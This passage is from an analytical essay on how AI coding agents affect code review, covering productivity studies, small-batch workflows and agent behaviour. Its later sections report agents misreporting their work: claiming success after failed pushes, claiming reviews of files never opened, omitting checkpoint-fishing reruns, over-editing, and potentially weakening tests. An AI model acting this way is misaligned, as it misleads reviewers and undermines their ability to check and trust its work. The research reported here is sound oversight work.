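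The effects shrink at each step from code to release. After developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and autonomous agents, they produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, touched 3.9 times as many files and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Agents that work alongside developers had the most uneven effect, increasing lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

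The drop from commits to releases may be less steep than it looks. The headline figures are 180% more commits and 30% more releases. But Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work on their own, because those agents can't release software directly. The 30% therefore comes from the other two tools, which raised releases by 10% and 20% (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32), while the 180% includes commits from all three.

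Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. With equal weights for code and human effort, and both starting at 1, this gives:

*output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code would raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but an elasticity this low caps the gain whatever the weights, much as Amdahl's law does.

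The researchers inferred the 0.25 from the shrinking effects, so it isn't separate evidence that human effort limits output. The pattern also doesn't show which kind of human effort is scarce. Between a commit and a release, people review code, test the product, decide whether it is ready and work out what users want. Some of the code may not have needed a release. In four app marketplaces, developers published more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and faster review would not have helped apps that people didn't want.

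This study also limits how far we can generalise from the flat pull request size at Jellyfish's customers. If developers write 17.3 times as many lines but make only 2.8 times as many commits, the average commit has about six times as many lines. Many people on GitHub work alone and add code to their own projects without opening a pull request, so they can commit thousands of generated lines at once. A company's review rules may force the same agent's work into smaller pieces. Huge diffs may therefore be common among people whose code nobody else reviews.

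### Is checking the slowest step?

Chen and Stratton provide the best evidence that checking is now the slowest step. They found that writing code got faster, reviews took longer, and finished work increased much less than the amount of code. But longer reviews don't prove that review is the slowest step, since a review that grows from two hours to three is still shorter than a step that takes ten.

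A better test is how much faster the whole process would become if review sped up. Chen and Stratton simulated this. In their model, output is 57.8% higher by 2031 and then stops growing if review stays at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. These results depend on assumptions about five years of progress, so they are much weaker evidence than the measured delays, but they show how a modest bottleneck could become severe.

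In METR's early trial, which points the other way, programmers spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The two findings are compatible, because those programmers used older tools that needed constant prompting, and METR didn't count the time reviewers spent on their pull requests. An agent that works alone for longer needs less prompting but produces more code that its user has not seen.

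### Do large changes save time?

None of these studies tests claim C, that a very large change saves little or no time. METR asked the programmers in its first trial to split any task that would take more than two hours, so it excluded the kind of work that produces a 5,000-line diff. The average pull request at Jellyfish's customers was short. The developers that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied produced far more code, but nobody recorded how long they took to check it.

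The results do count against the broader claim that checking uses up whatever time an agent saves. If the November estimates are right, firms finished 13.7% more work and spent less labour on coding, even after the extra labour on review. If staff numbers stayed the same, that means about 12% less time per finished issue (1 ÷ 1.137 = 0.88). The gain is modest for tools that write code so quickly, but checking didn't cancel it. Whether checking would cancel the gain for much larger changes depends on how fast review time grows with the size of the change.

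### Newer agents

All of these data are older than their publication dates suggest. Chen and Stratton's August version covers data only up to March 2026, when agents started 17% of the pull requests on GitHub. By September, agents started more than 40%, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Firms that had just bought agents in the spring may have since changed how they review code. An average over several years also gives little weight to the newest models.

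The latest evidence suggests that better models save people more time. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active work to make a script for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. But timing a script takes almost no human effort, so the results were much easier to check than those of most software work. The pilot also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI.

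Code output has also grown much more than productivity at Anthropic, whose programmers use agents heavily. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If slow checking were about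 to stop progress there, we might expect some sign of it, but much of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, which are easier to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Comparing work done with agents to work done without AI will get harder, because fewer programmers are willing to go without it. Researchers could test claim D, that small changes in a fast loop do better, without that comparison. They could give everyone the same agent, randomly assign each task to arrive as one large diff or a series of small ones, and count the hours of both author and reviewer.

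## Small changes and fast loops

Claim D is that small changes in a fast loop do better than one large change. Programmers worked this way long before agents, partly because a person could write only so much in a day. An agent removes that limit, so small steps are now worthwhile only if they make checking faster or mistakes easier to fix.

### The loop, step by step

The routine Karpathy kept for code that mattered to him is one version of a loop with six steps:

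1. State one goal that somebody can check. "Add gift cards" leaves most decisions open, but "a 50-euro card spent on a 30-euro order keeps 20 euros" is either true of the program or not. Writing such a sentence takes a few minutes and exposes questions the programmer hadn't considered.
2. Agree on a plan. Before writing any code, the agent describes which files it would change and how. Reading ten lines of plan takes a minute or two and can rule out a wrong approach, though only if the plan mentions it.
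3. Let the agent make one change. This catches nothing by itself, but if something breaks, the programmer knows where to look. The cost is a wait of a few minutes, which is often too short to start anything else.
4. Run the tests. They catch damage to existing behaviour, as long as a test covers it. A small program's tests finish in seconds, while a large program's may take an hour.
5. Read the diff. A reader can notice wrong assumptions, duplicated code and features nobody asked for, all of which can pass the tests. This is usually the most expensive step.
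6. Save the change as a commit or discard it. Saving takes seconds and leaves a working version to return to. Discarding wastes the time spent on that attempt, but nothing else depends on it yet.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives instructions for the agent that follow much the same loop. To fix a bug, the agent first writes a short script that reproduces it, then makes the smallest fix that works, then handles unusual cases. It starts with whatever reduces uncertainty most, so that a bad plan fails early, and it verifies each step before moving on.

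An agent that follows these instructions works in small steps but may still hand over a large change at the end. The small steps help the agent find its own mistakes, but the person has as much to read as before. The person gets smaller batches only if someone stops the agent between steps. Osmani, in *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, describes keeping a file of prompts, one for each task, that a tool such as Cursor can run one at a time.

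### One feature built both ways

Suppose the online shop wants to sell gift cards. An agent could deliver the feature as one 1,000-line change or as eight smaller ones.

| Change | Lines | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the code that adds up an order into one place | 120 | Existing tests still pass |
| 2. Store gift cards | 90 | Read what the shop records about a card |
| 3. Pay for an order with a card | 160 | Place a test order |
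| 4. Combine a card with another payment | 110 | Pay for a 70-euro order with a 50-euro card |
| 5. Refund an order to the card | 140 | Cancel the test order |
| 6. Sell cards and email the codes | 170 | Buy one |
| 7. Let staff look up and block cards | 130 | Block a card and try to spend it |
| 8. Show balances and update the help pages | 80 | Look at the pages |

The owners don't mention money left over on a card in their request. The agent assumes that a customer can use a gift card just once, like a discount code, so it records only whether someone has used the card. In the series, this mistake appears in the second change. The programmer sees there is nowhere to store a balance, discards 90 lines and asks again.

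In the large change, the same yes-or-no field is somewhere among 1,000 lines. The code for payments, refunds and help pages depends on it, and so do the agent's tests, which pass because they check that a card stops working after one order. Diff viewers usually list files alphabetically, so the programmer may read the checkout code before reaching the field that explains it. Fixing the mistake means rewriting perhaps 400 lines, which the programmer then has to read again. *Feedback With A Face* (2026), a blog post about software teams, makes the general point that a wrong guess is easy to correct if nobody has to undo the hundred decisions that followed.

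As a rough estimate, we again assume that reading takes 0.2 minutes a line, and that each request adds five minutes for writing it, running the tests and getting back into the subject.

| | One change | Eight changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets balances right | 205 min | 240 min |
| The agent gets balances wrong | 290 min | 263 min |

In this example, small changes add 35 minutes when nothing goes wrong and save 27 when the agent makes this mistake, so they save time on average only if the mistake happens in more than 56% of cases. These figures leave out the effort of working out how lines affect one another, and including it would favour small changes. The figures also depend on the programmer always noticing the mistake. Someone who misses it in the large diff would release a feature that takes money from customers.

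A good plan could remove most of the difference. If the plan had included "record whether a customer has used each card", the programmer could have corrected it before the agent wrote any code, and the single large change would have been quicker. Small changes help most with assumptions that show up only in the code, or that nobody recognises as wrong until they try the result. In *The Real AI Advantage*, Holub argues that this was always the purpose of short iterations, since few customers know what they want until they can try something. The shop's owners might try the third change and realise that a card should also pay for delivery.

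In *Conversational AI for Rapid Scientific Prototyping* (2026), a case study from a European Space Agency competition, the team also found it very hard to understand code generated hundreds of lines at a time, and much easier to improve code they had followed as it was built. They thought generating everything at once might still suit a web service, where the goal is clearer from the start than in research.

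### Finding a fault by halving the history

Three weeks later, a customer complains that the shop charged for delivery on a 52-euro order. One item was on sale, and the shop subtracted the discount twice when it compared the total with the 50-euro minimum for free delivery. No test covered this case, so the programmer writes one. It passes on last month's version and fails on today's, and there are 200 commits between the two.

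The programmer then runs the new test on the version halfway through. If it passes, the fault came later; if it fails, earlier. Each run halves the number of commits left to check, so eight runs are enough for 200 and ten for 1,000. Git, the most widely used system for storing a program's history, has a command called "bisect" that automates this search, and an agent can run it unattended.

The search ends at a single commit, which leaves the programmer little to read if it is the 120-line change that moved the totals code, but 1,000 lines to search if it is the whole gift card feature. The method also requires every commit to leave the program working, because a half-finished one can fail the test for unrelated reasons. Some teams combine all of a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which loses the small steps unless the pull request was small too. If the fault comes from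 outside the repository, for instance because a payment service changed its rules, no commit caused it.

### Tests before code

The agent's tests for the large change passed because they contained the same wrong assumption as the code. Programmers can avoid this by writing the test first. They turn the goal into a test in which a customer spends 30 euros from a 50-euro card and has 20 left. Then they run it and check that it fails, because a test that already passes can't show that the new code works. Finally, the agent writes code until the new test and all the old ones pass.

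The agent can draft the test, but a person should check that it matches the requirement. Reading five lines of test takes far less time than reading 160 lines of payment code, and any misunderstanding is easier to see there. The method works less well when people can't say in advance what they want, as with the look of a page. It also catches only the bugs someone thought to test for. The 20-euro test would still pass if two people could spend the same card at the same moment.

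A failing test helps the agent too, by showing it that something is broken. *A minimal workflow for AI-assisted coding*, by the blogger fffej, recommends adding other automatic checks, such as static analysis, which looks for likely mistakes without running the program, and fuzz testing, which tries large numbers of odd inputs. An agent could make a test pass by weakening it, so the instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* forbid editing existing tests.

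### Making each diff quicker to check

Some changes are quick to check if they arrive separately. The first gift card change moves code without altering what it does, so the programmer can mostly rely on the existing tests and skim the 120 lines. A change in behaviour hidden among the moved lines would be easy to miss. Google's guide *Small CLs* recommends moving or renaming code in a separate change from fixing a bug in it, but allows tiny clean-ups, such as renaming a local variable, in the same change as a fix.

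Previews and screenshots help reviewers check visible changes. Many teams set up a preview, a temporary running copy of the website, for each pull request, and some tools place before-and-after screenshots side by side. For the new help pages, a glance at the preview is a better check than reading the code that draws them. A preview is much less useful for checking refunds, because the page can display the right balance while the shop records the wrong one.

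When an attempt goes wrong, starting again is often quicker than repairing it, since the attempt may have taken the agent only five minutes. Repeated repairs can also leave bits of earlier attempts in the code that somebody has to read. If each attempt has a 70% chance of success and takes ten minutes to check, starting over until one succeeds takes about 14 minutes of checking on average. Starting over helps only if the failures are partly due to chance. If the request was vague, the next attempt will probably fail in the same way, so the programmer should rewrite the request first.

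### Google's guidance and stacked pull requests

Google's code review guide recommends that each change be small and self-contained. Under the guide, 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 is usually too many, but the number of files also matters. A 200-line change might be fine in one file but too large across 50. Tests belong in the same change as the code they cover. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone.

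Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, advises keeping changes below 500 lines, including tests, partly because reviewers generally have to relearn a change in each review round. A 1,000-line change that goes through three rounds could therefore mean reading 3,000 lines. If the reviewer objects to only one 100-line part, submitting the change as ten separate parts reduces this to 1,200 lines, because only that part is read three times. The difference is smaller if the review tool highlights what has changed since the last round.

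Individual programmers suggest similar limits. In *How to deal with long vibe-coded PRs?*, a user of the forum Hacker News asked how to review a 9,000-line pull request with 63 new files. Many commenters advised rejecting it or asking for smaller pieces, and one suggested refusing anything above 500 to 1,000 lines.

All these limits come from experience, not experiments. Google's guide gives no measurements of review time or missed faults. It also assumes that the author knows the code intimately and the reviewer doesn't. When an agent writes the code, the person submitting it may not know it either, which makes small changes more valuable. The guide warns that splitting a finished change can take a lot of work, but an agent can do some of it.

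Authors can stack small pull requests to avoid much of the wait for approval between them. The author submits the first change, immediately starts the second on top of it, and so on. Each pull request shows only what it adds to the one below, so the reviewer of the gift card storage change reads 90 lines instead of 210.

However, stacking brings back some of the risk that small changes are meant to remove. If the reviewer wants cards stored differently, the author has to update the six changes stacked on top, and if the reviewer rejects the feature, all of that work is wasted. Reviewers who see only pieces can also lose sight of the whole. For a large piece of work, Chromium recommends a design document that gives context for the series. Authors can also look for parts that don't depend on each other, such as the staff page and the code that sells gift cards, which could go to two reviewers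 at once.

Splitting a large change is harder after the agent has written all of it. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes an attempt to split an enormous pull request at Google's Office of the CTO. One piece needed a second before it could merge, the second needed a third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Meanwhile, colleagues were changing the same files. By the end of the week, the shared code was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. The team later let reviewers approve changes on condition that the tests passed, which removed 12-hour delays between time zones. This is one team's experience, but it suggests planning the pieces before the agent starts.

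### DORA's findings on batch size

The main survey evidence is DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the report, according to Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026). It is still the latest edition because DORA decided not to run a survey in 2026.

The survey measured batch size with three questions: how many lines the respondent's team had committed in its most recent change, how many changes it usually combined in a release, and how long a developer took to finish one task. Teams that used more AI reported better product performance, and the link was stronger among teams that worked in small batches. In those teams, AI use was also linked to less friction, though it made no measurable difference across all teams.

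The results for individuals were the opposite. People who used more AI felt more effective, but this link was slightly weaker in teams that worked in small batches. DORA thinks AI makes people feel effective mainly because it helps them generate a lot of code quickly, which matters less in such teams. It still considers small batches better overall, because a team's product matters more than how effective each person feels.

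DORA is highly certain that these patterns exist, but the report describes its results as comparisons, not effects, so small batches may not have caused them. Well-run teams may work in small batches and also get more out of AI for other reasons, such as better tests. DORA also looked at 15 team practices and built its model around the seven with substantial evidence, so some of the seven may look more important than they are.

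A more serious problem is that few respondents were using agents. In an interview with Coelho (2026), *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, the technology writer Jennifer Riggins points out that 61% of developers in the 2025 report had never interacted with one. The findings therefore mostly concern people who used AI in other ways, such as completing lines or answering questions. Agents also make the measure less reliable. When people wrote all the code, an hour-long task produced a small diff. An agent can write 5,000 lines in that hour, so a batch that counts as small when measured by time can be huge when measured in lines.

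Another finding fits the gift card example better. The link between AI use and individual effectiveness was stronger among people who committed their work frequently. A programmer can commit frequently while building a large change, and so may get some of the benefit of small steps even if the reviewer receives them all together.

DORA's guide *Working in small batches* calls small batches a "critical countermeasure" to the unstable releases that often accompany AI use. This goes further than the survey, which linked AI use to more instability but did not report that small batches reduced it. The researchers only suspected that large batches were part of the cause.

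The guide's methods are more useful. One is the feature toggle, a setting that hides unfinished work from customers. The shop could merge and release all eight gift card changes over several days, then switch the feature on when the last is ready. The code gets tested early, but programmers have to test the shop with the feature both on and off, and eventually remove the toggle. The guide also warns against regrouping small changes before testing or release, since that delays feedback just as a large change would.

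### What small steps cost

If the agent needs four minutes for each of the eight gift card changes, the programmer waits a total of 32 minutes, in stretches too short for other work. During a single half-hour run, they could do something else.

Frequent requests for approval can also make people less careful. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which developers asked to approve a constant stream of tiny changes, such as one-line improvements, start clicking "Approve" by reflex. Changes that seem too small to take seriously then get no real check, even though they would be easy to read. Google reports that reviewers rarely complain about changes being too small, but this refers to changes a colleague has prepared for review, which arrive much less often than an agent's requests.

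Splitting work into smaller changes doesn't reduce the total amount of work. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September, according to figures Riggins quotes in her interview with Coelho. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each change, 30,000 changes would take 2,500 hours, or the full working day of more than 300 people. Git couldn't handle the volume, so Anthropic replaced it with its own system.

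Some changes are useful only as a whole. Upgrading a library may require edits in 60 files, and the program won't run until they are all done. One Hacker News commenter who opposed huge pull requests made an exception for such upgrades and for large migrations. Google considers these cases very rare and advises authors to get the reviewer's consent first. Programmers can often add the new version next to the old one, move the code over file by file, and delete the old version at the end. But this means writing and checking temporary code, which may take longer than reviewing 60 nearly identical edits at once.

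Close supervision also limits how many agents one person can run. If an agent works for four minutes and the person needs six to check the result, each cycle takes ten minutes and the person can keep about 1.7 agents busy (10/6). If the agent works for 54 minutes and checking still takes six, the person can keep ten busy. But if checking time grows in proportion to the agent's work, the longer run needs 81 minutes of checking, and the limit is about 1.7 again. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if each line takes less time to check.

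People start parallel work anyway. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that 40% more automated test runs were active on unfinished branches of code on a typical day in August than in the first quarter of the year. Most teams were not shipping any faster. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the service that runs such tests, but we'd expect this pattern if people start more work than they can check.

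### How people choose the length of the leash

Developers with long plans often still give an agent only a few steps at a time. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes how 13 experienced developers worked with agents. Two had built plans of more than 70 steps with an agent's help, but they never let it carry out more than six at once. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. Three developers with unfamiliar tasks let the agent lead and didn't always read its code. They kept control by watching its decisions and the program's output, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages.

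Many programmers check code more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, wants a person to consider how an attacker might abuse any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted data. Osmani accepts that people working alone may read only the key parts if they have strong tests and try the product themselves. Three Dots Labs' *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* insists on reading critical code but describes often skipping review of user interface code that looks good and works. In the shop, the programmer might read every line about refunds and only glance at the help pages.

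Reviewers can't always tell which lines are risky. *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (JetBrains, 2026) points out that every line a model writes appears equally confident, so a difficult database change looks as safe as a routine one. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, worked with 17 practitioners to design review tools that would mark the risky parts of a change, and surveyed another 43 software professionals. The work shows what reviewers want but doesn't show whether such marks would be accurate.

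Programmers can also use an agent's record to decide how large its next change should be, if they lengthen the steps gradually and shorten them again after a failure. Twenty small changes in a row without a correction are limited evidence that the agent is ready for larger ones, because an agent that fails one time in ten would still manage that about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The record is also specific to the kind of task, so success with help pages is weak evidence about refunds.

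### Experiments on step size

No published experiment seems to have compared how long programmers take to check the same agent-written code as one large diff and as a series of small ones. In the nearest controlled study, Zhou and colleagues found that intermediate checks helped, but they varied when people checked an agent's steps, not the size of a diff.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers who chose their own approach. Those who gave the agent a whole issue, such as a bug report, used an average of 7.0 prompts per issue. Those who divided the issue into smaller tasks averaged 11.0, but could catch mistakes earlier. Some switched to smaller tasks after the agent returned an incomplete solution. Prompt counts are a poor guide to time, because 11 quick requests can take less time than seven long ones. Developers may also have divided the issues that looked hardest.

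*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (October 2026) comes closer to testing step size, but only for the agent's side of the work. It gives an agent the requirements all at once, one after another, or one after another with reports of problems in the code so far. The starting code, final requirements and acceptance checks stay the same. Comparing the runs with and without problem reports shows how much correction between steps helps the agent. Comparing all-at-once with gradual requirements is less informative about splitting a planned feature, because a programmer with a plan can tell the agent about all eight gift card changes from the start. The acceptance checks test the finished program, so they don't measure how long a person would need to check it.

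## How an agent's behaviour makes its code easier or harder to check

Two agents can fix the same bug equally well but leave a reviewer with very different amounts of work. One might change two lines, describe the change accurately and list the tests it ran, while the other rewrites the whole function and calls the job complete without mentioning that it skipped half the tests. Review time therefore depends partly on how the model behaves, which its developer can influence through training.

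### What developers object to

Developers often have to correct an agent for reasons other than faulty code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass removed almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

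| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. They are shares of the problems that developers complained about, so the 23% figure is not the share of sessions in which agents misreport their work. False reports that nobody noticed are not counted.

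About 90% of the episodes only made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The conversations rarely show how a problem ended. When they do, the agent had fixed it after the developer objected in 91% of cases and noticed it unprompted in 3%. This split is partly due to the method, which counted an episode only if the developer had objected.

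Problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. The evidence for the rise in misreporting is weaker, because the rise is not statistically significant within either code editors or terminals. Misreporting is more common in terminal sessions, which mostly came later, so part of the rise may reflect a change in which tools people used.

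### Editing more than the task needs

One developer in these sessions asked an agent why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slide's proportions, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Another developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. Developers were unusually likely to undo such extra work themselves, perhaps because clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to remove.

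Over-editing is a narrower habit, in which an agent fixes a bug but changes more code than the fix requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured it in *When Models Edit Too Much* by planting one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair, which never changed more than two lines. One function needed only one changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code for missing values. Both repairs passed the same five tests. At 0.2 minutes a line, reading the longer diff would take 13 minutes instead of less than one.

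The researchers scored each working repair by taking the share of the function's tokens (its words and symbols) that the model changed and subtracting the share that the smallest repair changes. If a function has 100 tokens, the bug requires changing one, and the model changes 31, the score is 0.30. At the high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.07. Claude Opus 4.7 also fixed more of the bugs (91% compared with 82%), so a model can make small edits without getting fewer repairs right.

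Three experienced programmers compared pairs of working repairs. In 95% of the pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority found the repair with the lower score easier to review, but nobody measured how long reviews took.

Zhu and colleagues also examined the extra code in the 530 most over-edited repairs. The model had added validation or fallbacks in 64% of them, and in 63% it had solved the whole task again in its own way. Some teams might welcome the extra validation. More worryingly, 35% of the repairs changed the function's outputs or side effects, so a reviewer has to work out whether anything else relied on the old behaviour.

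When the researchers asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess fell by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of bugs fixed rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Reviewers would still have some unnecessary code to read. Anthropic's prompting guide warns that Claude Opus 4.5 tends to over-engineer and suggests a similar instruction, to make only the changes the task needs.

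The functions in this study averaged ten lines, and a new feature has no known smallest version to compare with. The best evidence from real projects is indirect. Pham and Ghaleb found that projects later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes added by agents, compared with 4.1% of those added by people. Half of the removals of agent-added code came within three days. Some of that code may have been unnecessary, but agents also did more work on tests and documentation, which change often.

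### Whether the description matches the diff

A good description saves a reviewer time by explaining what a change is for and which parts matter, but a wrong one can be worse than none. Suppose an agent writes that the gift card feature sends refunds back to the card, but the diff has no code for this. A reviewer who trusts the description will approve the change without noticing that the refund code is missing, and a careful reviewer will have to search all 1,000 lines to be sure the code isn't there.

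Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 pull requests for mismatches between the description and the code, and found serious ones in 1.7%. They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. Of these, 45% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% contained generic or placeholder text.

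The 1.7% is probably too low, because their automatic score found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand. The score checks whether the description's length suits the size of the diff, whether the diff contains the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the kind of task. It can catch an agent that claims to have added tests without touching a test file, but it would miss the false claim about refunds.

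Projects merged 28% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub's Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged only 3% of those. Some were probably unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% and 82%. The remaining gap could mean that reviewers distrust bad descriptions, or that agents describe their work badly when the work itself has gone badly.

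Agents seem to describe single steps better than whole changes. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did (median similarity 0.72 compared with 0.68), but agents' pull request descriptions matched the commit messages slightly less well (0.86 compared with 0.88). These differences are small, and the agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. If the pattern still holds, it modestly favours small changes, because a description of one step is more likely to be right.

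Neatly formatted pull request descriptions may not help reviewers much. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex used the most headings and lists and got the fastest decisions. But that speed may have other causes, since Codex also made smaller changes, and people may have checked many of them before opening a pull request. Cursor's descriptions were unusually polite, yet they drew the highest share of negative comments.

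### False reports of success

An agent that has worked for an hour usually ends with a short report, which may be all the user reads before accepting the work. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed 339 claims that agents made about their work and then withdrew or corrected when the user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after real edits and passing tests. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and saw it start in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would no longer hang, but the user tried it immediately and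 it hung.

The researchers also compared 435 randomly chosen reports with the records of the agents' work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports and three or more in 13%. The 37% figure is a better estimate of how common the problem is than Tang and colleagues' 22.6%, because it includes claims that no user had challenged.

Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work by the agent. One case in ten took more than half an hour. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. Users probably lose more time checking reports that turn out to be accurate. If more than a third of reports contain something false and nobody can tell which, the user has to check all of them.

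Agents also misreport how much they have read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, all small enough for the models to take in at once. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

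Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in some of the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew there was more to check. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore describe demanding reviews and may be much lower in everyday work.

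An agent's write-up can also mislead without saying anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better method for training AI models. When they struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns.

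On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain from a recent human-designed method. After Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements that didn't count, the figure fell to 15%. Both write-ups overstated how new the methods were. Researchers had to check every result, and Owen and Bye think this need for checking reduces the value of using AI for this work.

Training may encourage such reports. If a grader sees only the final report, a confident account of unfinished work can score higher than an honest one. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews, so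 this training had not solved the problem, at least for this kind of task.

### The work record as evidence

A coding agent leaves a record of the files it read, the commands it ran, their output, and the edits it kept or abandoned. Reviewers usually see only the diff and the description. In *Information Needs in Code Review*, Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026) took 11 things reviewers want to know, mostly from earlier research on human code review, and examined which of them a reviewer could learn from the record.

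They concluded that a record is enough to fully answer only one question, which is where the change came from, including the model and the prompt. It offers partial evidence on nine others and can't show what specialised expertise a change requires. The table gives examples of what a record can and can't show.

| Reviewer's question | What the record can show | What the reviewer still has to judge |
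|---|---|---|
| Was the change necessary? | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit | Whether the failure matters |
| Did the tests pass? | Which tests ran after the last edit, and whether the agent wrote or altered them | Whether they cover the new behaviour |
| Did the agent overlook anything? | Search results that it never opened | Whether those places needed a change |
| Were there other approaches? | Edits that the agent tried and reversed | Whether one of them was better |

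Evidence of what the agent overlooked could be especially useful for a large change, because code the agent forgot to change doesn't appear in the diff. For the online shop's currency change, the record might show that the agent searched for uses of the price function, got 14 results and opened nine. The reviewer can then look at the other five.

Raw records of an agent's work are often too long to read during a review. Estes and colleagues propose showing a short summary beside the diff, with each item linked to the step it came from and the agent's reasoning labelled as its own explanation. They have not yet tested this with reviewers. In one study they cite, giving an AI reviewer the full record was not the best way to separate correct fixes from incorrect ones.

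Software can also compare an agent's report with the record. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim for the kinds of error they had found earlier. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find such claims, it caught 60%. A detector like this could show a user which parts of a report to check, but it can't find a bug that doesn't show up in the record.

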